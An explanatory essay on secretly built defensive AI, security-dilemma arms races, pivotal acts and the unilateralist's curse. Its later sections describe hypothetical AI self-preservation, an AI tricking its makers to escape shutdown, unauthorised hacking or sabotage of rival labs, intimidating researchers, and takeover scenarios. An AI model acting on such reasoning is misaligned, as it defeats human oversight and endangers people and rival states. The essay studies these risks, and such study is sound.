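# Secretly built defensive AI: the pressure toward unilateral action and the dynamics of security-driven arms races

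## The scenario and the ideas needed to judge it

A defensive AI is an AI system that a state or company builds or holds to protect itself from an outside threat, whatever else the system can do. The threat could be a rival's armed forces, a rival's own AI programme, or an AI system that nobody controls any longer. Most writing on the subject concerns a possible race between the United States and China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to the US Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of such races, cites the recommendation as a sign that the idea was gaining influence in American politics. The debate is about whether the people who hold a defensive AI, or the system itself, would come under pressure to act alone against rivals,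 and whether the fear behind the project would lead to an arms race, a loss of human control, or a concentration of power.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, while *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires that level in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No one has a measure of how much more capable that is, but Rendall and his co-authors suggest the gap could be as wide as the one between humans and frogs.

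A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overrule all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as a level of advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Unlike AGI and superintelligence, which are levels of capability, it depends on its holder's position relative to everyone else. Two rivals with equally capable superintelligences might have no such advantage over each other, and a system well short of superintelligence might confer one if nobody else had anything similar. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy. A state that can devastate a rival but cannot prevent retaliation does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

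### Five steps from fear to action

In this scenario, leaders perceive a threat, start a project, keep it secret and gain a lead, and then someone decides whether to use that lead. Each step depends on conditions that may not hold.

A perceived threat leads to an AI project only if leaders hold certain beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the view that a state should race to AGI. They are that another actor is racing or probably will, that the state's security depends on who wins, that AGI is feasible soon, and that whoever alone controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage. The first two describe the threat, and the last two make AI the answer to it. Any of these beliefs can influence leaders even if it is false. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case for loosening AI rules to win a race, argues that rivals would act on rumours of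 a breakthrough.

 

Leaders who hold all four beliefs could still seek an agreement with the rival or strengthen their own networks' defences instead. They will start a project only if they expect those alternatives to fail or come too late. They also need the means. Katzke and Futerman expect the first superintelligence project to require so many resources that only rich states in control of AI laboratories, data centres and chip plants could attempt it. A company would need resources on that scale or a government's help.

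To stay secret, the project would have to hide its staff, chips and electricity use from foreign intelligence services, which Katzke and Futerman think is probably impossible at the necessary scale. They argue that the lead could become decisive only if military capability rose suddenly, because other states could keep pace with a gradual rise through projects of their own. The lead would also have to undermine existing deterrents, above all a rival's ability to answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Analysts dispute whether any AI could do this.

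At the final step, the holders must be able to direct the system, and their lead must let them do something they couldn't do before, such as sabotaging one rival's data centres or carrying out a pivotal act, a single action that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. They must also judge that waiting would be worse. They have little reason to hurry if they expect their lead to last for decades, but much more if they expect to lose it within months.

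Each step depends on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole scenario is the product of each step's probability given the earlier steps. If, for illustration, each of the five probabilities were 70%, the full sequence would have a chance of about 17%. But some of the harms require only part of the sequence. An arms race can begin as soon as a rival suspects that a project exists, even if the project never gains a lead, and humans can lose control of a capable system that nobody decided to use.

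### Whose action?

"Pressured toward unilateral action" can mean two different things. Suppose a government builds a defensive AI to guard its power grid. A minister might order the system to disable a rival's data centres. This would be unilateral use, in which the people who control an AI order it to act against others without the consent of those affected. Or the operators might tell the system only to guard the grid, and it might break into the rival's network to stop attacks at their source. This would be unauthorised action, in which the system goes beyond what its operators permitted.

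Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make much the same distinction between misuse of an aligned AGI and takeover by a misaligned one, where "aligned" means that a system acts as its users or designers intend. They point out that the two dangers depend on different assumptions, so an argument against one does little to rule out the other. Better alignment would reduce the risk of unauthorised action but would not restrain a minister. It might even make unilateral use more tempting, because the minister could rely on the system to carry out the order. The relevant evidence for unilateral use is how leaders behaved when they held new weapons, while for unauthorised action it is tests and incidents involving AI systems.

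Broad instructions make it unclear what a system is permitted to do. If operators tell a system to prevent all attacks on the grid and it breaks into a foreign network to do so, the operators may disagree about whether they had permitted the break-in. The two problems can also make each other worse. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible standoff in which humans fear that an AI system will gain the upper hand and the system's planning accounts for the chance that they will shut it down. Each side could then have an incentive to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate. International relations scholars know this pattern well from the behaviour of states.

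### The security dilemma

In the classic account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) wrote that a security dilemma exists when many of the means by which a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. It can arise without an aggressor. Householders can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors, but states rarely have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

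Jervis begins with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters eat well if they all cooperate to trap a stag, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will chase the rabbit, because staying at his post alone would leave him with nothing. Jervis considers the fear of this outcome the strongest driver of the security dilemma. He gives the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb as an example. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Anyone who believes that AGI confers a decisive strategic advantage is in the advocates' position, because they expect that coming second would mean subjection to the winner.

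The severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, which is how easy the technology makes attacking compared with defending. Jervis separates the cost of building forces from the advantage of using them first. Suppose one side spends a dollar on forces that could attack, and the other can restore its safety by spending 50 cents. If the first side responds in the same proportion, it spends 25 cents, and the exchange dies out after a total of two dollars. If each side must instead spend $1.50 to offset every dollar the other spends, each round is larger than the last and the race has no natural end. The advantage of striking first matters most in a crisis. When it is large, even a state that wants peace may attack because it fears being attacked first.

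The other variable is whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Fixed fortifications protect territory and cannot invade anyone. Where such a difference exists, a state can arm itself without threatening its neighbours, and its neighbours can take the appearance of attacking weapons as a warning. The two variables together give Jervis's four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
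|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors, and crises tend to become wars. Europe before 1914 comes closest. | The dilemma exists but is milder, and peaceful states can often all be safe at once. Most of history comes closest. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces can be told apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, and preparations for attack give warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to acquire attacking forces, and aggressors reveal themselves by acquiring them. |

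The top left situation resembles a danger Bostrom describes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that new military technologies could start arms races in which whoever strikes first has a decisive advantage. But much also depends on what leaders believe about the balance between attack and defence. Before 1914, European leaders thought attack had the advantage, and they planned quick offensives. Trenches and machine guns then gave the advantage to the defence. Jervis argues that Europe would have been in the doubly stable situation if leaders had understood the technology they already owned. Governments would have even less experience to go on when guessing whether AI favours attack or defence.

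The security dilemma explains how states that want only safety can come into conflict, but it explains much less when one of them wants conquest. Jervis himself later argued that it did not cause the Cold War, as Gavin recounts in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. Fear on both sides of an AI race would therefore not be enough to show that fear caused the race.

### An AI that finds flaws in software

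Suppose the operators of an AI system that searches software for flaws give it the code of a widely used operating system, and it returns a list of errors that would let an outsider take over a computer. The operators can use the list to repair their own machines or, if a rival runs the same operating system, to break into the rival's. The system works the same way in both cases, and only the use of its results differs. Rendall and colleagues make the general point that AI could improve cybersecurity but is also a potent tool for undermining it.

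A rival that discovers the system therefore learns what its owner could do but very little about what the owner intends. Jervis found a similar difficulty in research on anti-submarine warfare. A state that wants to know whether its own missile submarines are safe has to study how an enemy might find them, and that knowledge also helps it hunt the enemy's submarines.

The flaw-finder belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, where rivals cannot tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. Its column is less certain. Defence has the advantage if defenders can repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, but attack has it if repairs take months and new flaws keep appearing. The owner's conduct could give a rival some evidence of intent that the flaw-finder's capabilities do not. An owner who reports flaws to the software's maker helps protect everyone who uses the software, including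 rivals, and gives up the chance to exploit those flaws once users install the repair. An owner preparing an attack has reason to keep the flaws secret. But steady reports would also reveal that the flaw-finder exists, so an owner who wants to hide it cannot reassure rivals this way.

### Why secrecy makes the dilemma worse, and why leaders choose it

The warning that peaceful states receive in the bottom row of the table depends on openness. Jervis notes that it works when a state cannot disguise its acquisition of attacking weapons and needs a fair amount of time to acquire them. He adds that weapons depending on surprise are "almost always offensive", and he finds the same principle behind bans on carrying concealed weapons. A government that uncovers a rival's hidden AI project thus has some grounds for assuming the project is offensive, even if its founders wanted only protection.

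AI makes the guesswork harder. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI capabilities, unlike planes or missiles, are hard to count, and that current methods of assessing them are imprecise. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* adds that AI is developed in commercial clouds, the rented data centres that also serve ordinary businesses, which makes monitoring difficult. A government that can't measure a rival's capabilities well has to plan for a range of possibilities, and the worst of them can dominate its plans. A 90% chance that the hidden project is harmless may not reassure it much if it sees a 10% chance that the project will lead to its own subjection.

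Secrecy also affects the country that practises it. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that when security agencies classify AI work and restrict who takes part, they create a psychological distance that lets abstract images of threat dominate. If this is right, the fear that started the project is less likely to be corrected once work is under way, because fewer people with direct knowledge of AI can question it. The argument is theoretical, and testing it would require observing actual classified projects.

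Leaders still have strong reasons to choose secrecy, including the risks of theft and sabotage. A trained AI system is a set of files, and a rival that copied them could wipe out much of a lead overnight. Katzke and Futerman reason that states which expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage would see a rival's project as a threat to their existence, and might respond with espionage, cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. They see three conditions under which a state could race without a serious risk of war: its adversaries do not grasp what superintelligence would mean, do not know about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. A state can most directly try to bring about the second, by keeping its project secret.

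Leaders may also build in secret to avoid political opposition at home. Katzke and Futerman note that racing in secret shuts out public input, though they describe this as an effect of secrecy and do not claim that leaders seek it. Leaders who expected voters, legislators or their own engineers to object could well find that effect convenient.

A project causes the most strain when it is partly hidden, because rivals then know enough to be afraid but too little to be reassured. A perfectly hidden project would alarm nobody, and a fully open one would at least let rivals check some of their fears. As far as outsiders can tell, frontier AI development has not become that secretive. Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they did not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

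## The case for building first and using the lead to stop rivals

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Eliezer Yudkowsky both argue that the first builder of a defensive AI has to use its lead to restrict everyone else, because guarding its own networks and territory would not be enough. Aschenbrenner fears that an authoritarian state will reach superintelligence first. Yudkowsky fears that somebody, no matter who, will eventually build an AI that kills everyone.

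### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team before publishing *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, in June 2024. Lawfare, a law and national security publication, noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. He makes the case for a state-led project mainly in two essays, *The Free World Must Prevail* and *IV. The Project*.

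Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. His model is the Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead, and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a similar advantage, because billions of automated scientists would do a century of military research in less than a decade. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. If AI systems took over AI research and improved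 themselves quickly, a lead of months might be enough.

He thought China could compete for that advantage, although American companies were ahead in 2024. Chinese factories could already make chips at the level of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, and he estimated that a Huawei chip gave only two to three times less performance per dollar than its Nvidia equivalent. In a decade China had also added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. He believed China could steal whatever else it needed, including the trained models.

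Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty to end such a race would collapse, because a state that cheated could gain a decisive lead within months. Each side would know the other could do this, so neither could risk waiting. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each still had thousands of warheads and a cheater would have gained little by building a few more.

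He then argues that safety depends on the size of the lead. A country with a two-month lead could not stop to check whether its systems were still under control, but one with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety work and still be ahead. The usual worry is that racing makes AI more dangerous. Aschenbrenner agrees when the race is close, and his remedy is to build a larger lead.

He believes only a government could hold such a lead, because no private company could protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service. He also objects to a chief executive commanding what would be the most powerful weapon in existence. The researchers would work in a secure facility, but he wants Congress involved. He does not want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which even the vice president did not know about.

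The plan ends with an offer to China and other adversaries. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules. Aschenbrenner models this on nuclear nonproliferation, in which the United States offered help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and backed the rules with its military power. He wants the project to enforce the new regime and to shut down rogue superintelligences that emerge from careless projects elsewhere, though he does not propose a surprise attack on China. Such enforcement would be a unilateral use of AI wherever the countries concerned had not agreed to it.

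Most of this argument depends on the claim about military power. If a two-year lead brought only an ordinary advantage, coming second would be tolerable and a treaty would be easier to keep. The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead can decide a conventional war. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war isn't evidence that a lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner's argument that it could relies on conjecture about technologies nobody has built.

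If superintelligence brings complete dominance, nothing would hold the United States to the promise in its final offer once China had given up its own programme. Chinese leaders who shared Aschenbrenner's view of the technology would understand this while they could still act, and he expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous" in that period. The leader could use a two-year lead for safety work, but its rival would know during those two years that it was losing.

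Government control would not be enough to keep the lead secure either. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that existing supply chains could carry Chinese trojan horses into a national programme's data centres. Moving those supply chains to the United States would take years, and most AI chips are fabricated and packaged in Taiwan.

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive. He expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not it is a good idea. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the EA Forum, rejects that label and argues that his way of talking about national security makes the dangerous world he predicts more likely. The security dilemma partly supports this criticism, because an official in Beijing who reads that Washington is bound to start a crash programme has a reason to start one first. But the criticism does not show that the forecast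 is wrong, since a forecast can come true because people acted on it.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts have a mixed record so far. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on a personal blog, Dubach finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where Aschenbrenner expected a security response but commercial deals and looser export controls followed. His premise that democracies must lead has lasted better. Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, takes the same position on developing and deploying AI in its policy statement *2028 AI Leadership*.

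### Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky's argument would apply even if every government were friendly. He made it in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay now available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that weaker and weaker groups become able to build what only the leader could build before, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading group gains the ability to destroy the world, five other groups will have it too. If the powerful groups all agreed to hold back, they would only buy time unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

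Yudkowsky argues that a careful group can't protect the world by building an AI that is safe only because it is weak. He compares such a system to a sponge, which is also very safe but does nothing to stop a less careful laboratory (his example is Facebook AI Research) from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that while only a few groups have AGI, one of them has to perform a "pivotal act", using its AGI to prevent everyone else from building a lethal one. His usual example is an AI that burns all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI systems. He says he doesn't advocate this. He chose it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the system would have to be, and because every pivotal act he knows of is too extreme for polite discussion.

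A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* observed that people use "pivotal act" to mean either taking permanent control of the world or preventing any other AGI from doing so for the foreseeable future. The commenter thought the second might be much easier. Yudkowsky's argument requires only the second, but a group able to destroy every GPU on Earth might struggle to convince anyone that it would go no further.

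Yudkowsky says the plan is dangerous to carry out because no AI could be both powerful enough to perform a pivotal act and weak enough to be safe. The group would face opponents at roughly its own level, and if it could stop them by ordinary means, it would not need the AI. It therefore needs a system that can do things its builders could not work out for themselves, and such a system is powerful enough to kill them. He compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design actively prevents this. The builders would also have to succeed on the first critical try, because a serious failure would leave nobody alive to try again.

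Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that carried out the task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he believes that current methods are not on course to meet even that standard. His argument is therefore conditional. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* makes explicit that if it makes sense to build such an AGI at all, the obvious thing to do with it is to stop the others. A reader could accept every step of this argument and still conclude that nobody should build one.

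A government's leaders could also agree with Yudkowsky that others will soon build lethal AI, but be more confident than he is that their own system would obey them. They would then have a strong reason to act. The leaders most likely to try a pivotal act would be those least worried about their own AI.

### Critch's reply

In April 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch responded to people who wanted AI laboratories to plan for such an act. He had heard their argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022) reduces it to two premises and a conclusion. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy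 the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts both premises, with one change. He would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows", because the original wording already implies that the group is responsible for stopping everyone else. He calls the conclusion fallacious for the same reason. A group with AGI does not have to use it directly against other projects, and it will probably have developed other surprising capabilities long before it has AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who did not believe they were possible, and the outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

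He also argues that intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm even if the act never happens. The group would have to recruit people willing to hack competitors, sabotage their equipment or threaten them. These recruits would distrust other institutions, which would stop cooperating with them. As the group grew, its members would start to distrust each other, and they might suspect a new employee with unusual opinions of being about to betray the plan. In a follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch imagines a chief executive whose employees are prepared to violate others' property for the greater good. The executive would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company.

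If the group did obtain a powerful system, Critch expects its members to feel pressure to use it unilaterally and quickly, before competitors could shut them down or defend themselves. The pressure comes partly from what the group hired them to do, since people who have spent years preparing to save the world by force will find it hard to decide that it is not yet time to act.

Rivals would find out that the group was willing to cross their boundaries, because employees change jobs and talk. They would fear for their physical safety as well as for their influence over the future. Critch expects them to race harder and take more risks, each hoping to carry out its own plan first. If a rival believed the group would destroy its hardware as soon as it could, the rival would also have reason to strike while the group was still weak.

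Critch's claims about institutions are predictions, and he offers no case of an organisation that tried this and suffered the consequences he predicts. His claims probably apply better to companies than to states. Armies and intelligence services routinely recruit people for adversarial work and still function, so a government project might avoid some of the internal trouble. But it could cause more fear abroad, because a state has more means to act on its intentions.

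Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable the hardware of a runaway AI, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, and keep them for emergencies, but he objects to AI developers planning to build them themselves. One commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts have usually given up on persuading institutions such as the United Nations, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Critch's alternative is clearly better if governments respond to evidence, but if they don't, he has shown that the pivotal act is dangerous without showing how to avoid the disaster it was meant to prevent.

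### Pivotal outcomes reached by many actors

Critch tries to fill this gap in a follow-up post. He agrees that humanity may need a drastic change of direction, which he calls a pivotal outcome, but he wants many institutions to bring it about in pieces. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the parts. Critch thinks the process would be safer because the world would not change all at once and nobody would have reason to fear a sudden move by one group.

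Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

Other commenters on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* raised practical difficulties. A sensitive detector would shut down harmless computers, while a less sensitive one would miss a rogue AI that behaved normally until it was ready to act. Regular updates might improve the detector, but they would also give attackers a way to compromise it. If the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia, somebody would have to decide whether to attack equipment on foreign soil. The distributed process would then require a decision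 much like a pivotal act, though more parties might share in making it.

Another commenter argued that extra participants could slow a project and make it less likely to cause a disaster itself, but that a disaster may become more likely overall if a less careful group finishes first. The commenter compared this to the American ban on some COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from faulty tests but caused much greater harm by limiting testing. This objection is strongest when time is short, because many small changes in law and practice could add up to a safer world over ten years, but probably not over a few months.

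### Could a law-abiding AI defend the world?

The pivotal-act argument also depends on the assumption that a safe AI could not protect people peacefully, though its owners could use their head start to have it repair software, develop vaccines and catch dangerous projects early.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that even very capable good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones. Attacking may be easier than defending. People may not trust the good AGI enough to let it do what is necessary, and it may lack the resources. In some cases the only adequate defence would be to prevent the bad AGI from existing. He doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

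The law adds another restriction. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that an AI which obeys its owners would have to act through people and companies who are legally liable, so in practice it could not operate outside the law. If such an AI discovered that a foreign laboratory was about to run a lethal AI, it could warn the authorities and protect its owners' computers. Breaking into the laboratory to stop the run would be a crime, even if nothing else could work in time.

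A rule that a defensive AI must obey the law would stop many unilateral acts by companies but relatively few by governments. A government can authorise its own agencies to break into foreign computers and describe the operation as self-defence.

Byrnes suggests that the remaining options may all be extreme. Someone could forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI, build an enormous defence system, or let friendly AGIs protect the world without accepting human correction. The last option would by definition be a loss of control, though one the builders had chosen. Seth Herd, in a comment on *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, similarly thinks that probably only nonproliferation or a benevolent takeover could work in the long term. Both writers reason from scenarios, and their conclusions would be considerably weaker if defence had the advantage.

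### If one system pulls ahead very fast

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, agrees with critics of pivotal acts that such plans look hostile and could provoke pre-emptive action. But she points out that the critics tend to assume AI will improve gradually, with several groups staying close together. She considers the case where one system improves too fast for anyone else to catch up. One answer would be a trustworthy multinational project. If that proved impossible and a single group could build an aligned AI, that group would need a plan that others could accept.

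She proposes a list of public commitments. The most important is that nobody should predictably regret supporting the project or failing to oppose it. The project would obey international law, compensate economies it disrupted, and generally refuse to supply military technology to any side in a conflict. It would use superhuman persuasion only to argue for true conclusions with valid arguments. It could break the law to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, but only as far as strictly necessary. If a laboratory was about to release an AI that would kill millions and the authorities would not act in time, the project could sabotage it.

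These commitments address Critch's worry about fear better than a secret plan to burn GPUs does, but they require much more of the AI. Yudkowsky wants a system that can do one huge task and as little else as possible, whereas Kosoy's would have to find good plans within a set of legal and ethical limits. She accepts this because she thinks a full superintelligence may be easier to align than a restricted one.

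A commenter asked how anyone could know in advance that they were in the fast scenario, and worried about people who convince themselves that the world will end unless they do something terrible. Kosoy replied that the builders would need to know only that their AI was aligned. She considers the evidence about fast improvement far from conclusive in either direction. Her commitments could reassure people only if they were public and believable, which is impossible for a project that hides its existence. The exception for catastrophes also still lets the project decide for itself when it may break the law.

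### The unilateralist's curse

That judgement becomes more dangerous when several groups are in a position to make it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why. Suppose that *N* groups could each carry out some act, such as disabling all rival AI projects. The act would in fact do more harm than good, but each group has only an imperfect estimate of its value. Let *p* be the chance that a given group mistakenly judges the act to be good. Each group then has a chance of 1 − *p* of judging correctly. If their errors are independent, all of them judge correctly with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is

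*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If ten groups each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. This is true even if none of them is reckless or selfish, because the most optimistic group decides for everyone.

The problem grows quickly with the number of groups. In the paper's main example, errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the act has a true value of −1. A single group would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four groups, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

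Bostrom and colleagues cite the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible historical case. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether his disclosure was a mistake.

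Their remedy is a principle of conformity, under which a group that could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. The groups could begin by sharing their evidence, but builders of secret AI systems may not know who the others are, and the evidence they would need to share may be what they are hiding. A group can also correct for the bias by itself, by estimating how good the act is likely to be on the assumption that it rates the act more highly than any other group does. In one version of the model, acts are on average neither good nor bad and the groups' errors are as large as the real differences between acts. Each group should then act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two groups, or 1 when there are four. To use this rule, a group needs a rough idea of how many others there are, which it will lack when everyone is building in secret.

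### When the curse applies

If only one group can act, *N* is 1 and the chance of a mistaken act in the example falls from 40% to 5%. A single holder of a decisive strategic advantage would therefore avoid the curse, although it could still be wrong. The danger is greatest while several groups are close to such an advantage. It can also reappear within a single project if a minister, a general and an engineer with access could each activate the system alone.

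The 40% figure also assumes independent errors, but rival governments that rely on the same forecasts and the same alarming test results will tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten groups always made the same judgement, the chance of a mistaken act would be 5% again. If they did so half the time and judged independently otherwise, it would be about 23%. However, correlated judgement also makes agreement less reassuring, because ten governments that have all read the same report provide little more evidence than one.

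The unilateralist's curse also doesn't arise when the act is beneficial and inaction would be disastrous. Suppose a pivotal act would prevent extinction, and each of ten groups independently has a 30% chance of recognising this. At least one would act about 97% of the time, so it would be good for many groups to be able to act. Yudkowsky argues that some such act is necessary, and the curse cannot refute that. But because of the curse, a group that thinks it has found such an act has reason to trust its own judgement less.

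The same arithmetic can count against cooperation. Bostrom and his co-authors note that one party can block a good initiative that needs everyone's consent, such as a treaty that every signatory must ratify. If ten states each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty would fail about 40% of the time. Critch's pivotal process would have this weakness if it required unanimity, but would largely avoid it if each state could adopt the measures on its own.

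*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that a general preference for conformity would do more harm than good. It cites people such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, who acted against the prevailing opinion of their time. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history may not favour their principle, since much progress came from people whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. But most of those people could have done only limited damage if they had been wrong. A mistaken attempt to shut down every AI project in the world could start a war, or release the kind of AI it was supposed to prevent.

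The model also assumes that all the groups are trying to serve the common good and disagree only about the facts. But states that build defensive AI out of fear are trying to protect themselves. A government might correctly calculate that disabling a rival's data centres would make its own country safer and the rest of the world less safe, and do it anyway. Better information about the effect on the world would not change its mind.

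## Whether the AI itself would move from defence to attack

Aschenbrenner, Yudkowsky and Critch mainly discuss what people would do with a powerful AI. But an AI that makes its own plans could also find reasons to attack that its owners never gave it. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that any AI with large enough aims would prepare for war against its rivals, even if its builders wanted it only to protect people.

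### From self-preservation to preparing for war

In a 2008 paper, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed that advanced AI systems with very different aims would share certain instrumental goals, which are goals a system pursues because they help with almost any final aim. An AI that guards a power grid can't do its job if somebody switches the AI off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody designed it to value its own survival. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would let it examine more network traffic. Nick Bostrom later listed five such goals: self-preservation, keeping its current aims, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

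Turchin and Denkenberger add military power. They define militarisation broadly, as creating the means to kill an opponent or change his will without negotiating, together with a strategy for winning a contest over world domination. Hacking into a rival laboratory and destroying its work would count, so an AI would not need tanks.

The argument applies to any AI that must exist for a long time, or whose goals have no limit in space or time, because other people or systems will eventually get in its way. This includes an AI built for protection. To keep everyone safe from hostile AI, it has to be able to reach everyone and stop any hostile system before it becomes too strong. If its success were in doubt, it might sacrifice some lives to save many more. Turchin and Denkenberger expect early systems to be especially dangerous, because a system that is short of time and not yet superintelligent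 might choose crude methods such as provoking a nuclear war. A more advanced system could perhaps win without killing anyone.

The claim also extends to AI systems that do not try to maximise anything. On this view, such a system would either lose to its rivals or adopt military goals until the contest was over, much as civilians serve as soldiers in wartime. This assumes that the loser disappears. If several systems could coexist, an AI that declined to fight might survive but control less of the world.

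### Five kinds of opponent

Turchin and Denkenberger think a protective AI would have to deal with its own makers first, because they can switch it off. It might trick them or exploit flaws in their software to escape. States are the most powerful opponents at present. An AI that quietly disabled a country's nuclear missiles might hurt nobody, but the country would regard this as an act of war. The conflict would probably be more violent if states had strong AI and cyber weapons, because the AI could no longer win easily.

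Other AI teams may be a more urgent target than states, since any of them could build an equally powerful AI. The AI might erase their hard drives, insert errors in their code or phone researchers late at night to intimidate them. If a team succeeded anyway, each of the two AIs would have to guess whether the other was lying about its goals. Turchin and Denkenberger also include hypothetical opponents, such as a future AI or one from another planet. Defeating existing rivals would not rule these out, so an AI that prepares for every rival it can imagine would never have a reason to disarm.

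An AI that guards one country's grid would have fewer threats to consider. A foreign laboratory would be a threat only if its work might be used against the grid, and aliens are hardly relevant to a system that will be replaced in ten years.

A rival AI would probably appear sooner if more teams were close to success. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine 1,000 teams that each succeed at a random time within the same year, and they put the median time between the first and second successes at around eight hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average gap would be 8.76 hours. The median would be closer to six, because random timing produces many short gaps and a few long ones.

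The number of teams matters much more than this small error. Turchin and Denkenberger concede that most of the world's AI teams work on narrow systems, not AGI. If only ten teams were in the race, the average gap would be more than a month. Assuming that finishing dates are spread evenly over the year also makes the race look closer than it might be. If the 1,000 dates instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months, most teams would finish near the middle, and the first would on average be almost four weeks ahead of the second.

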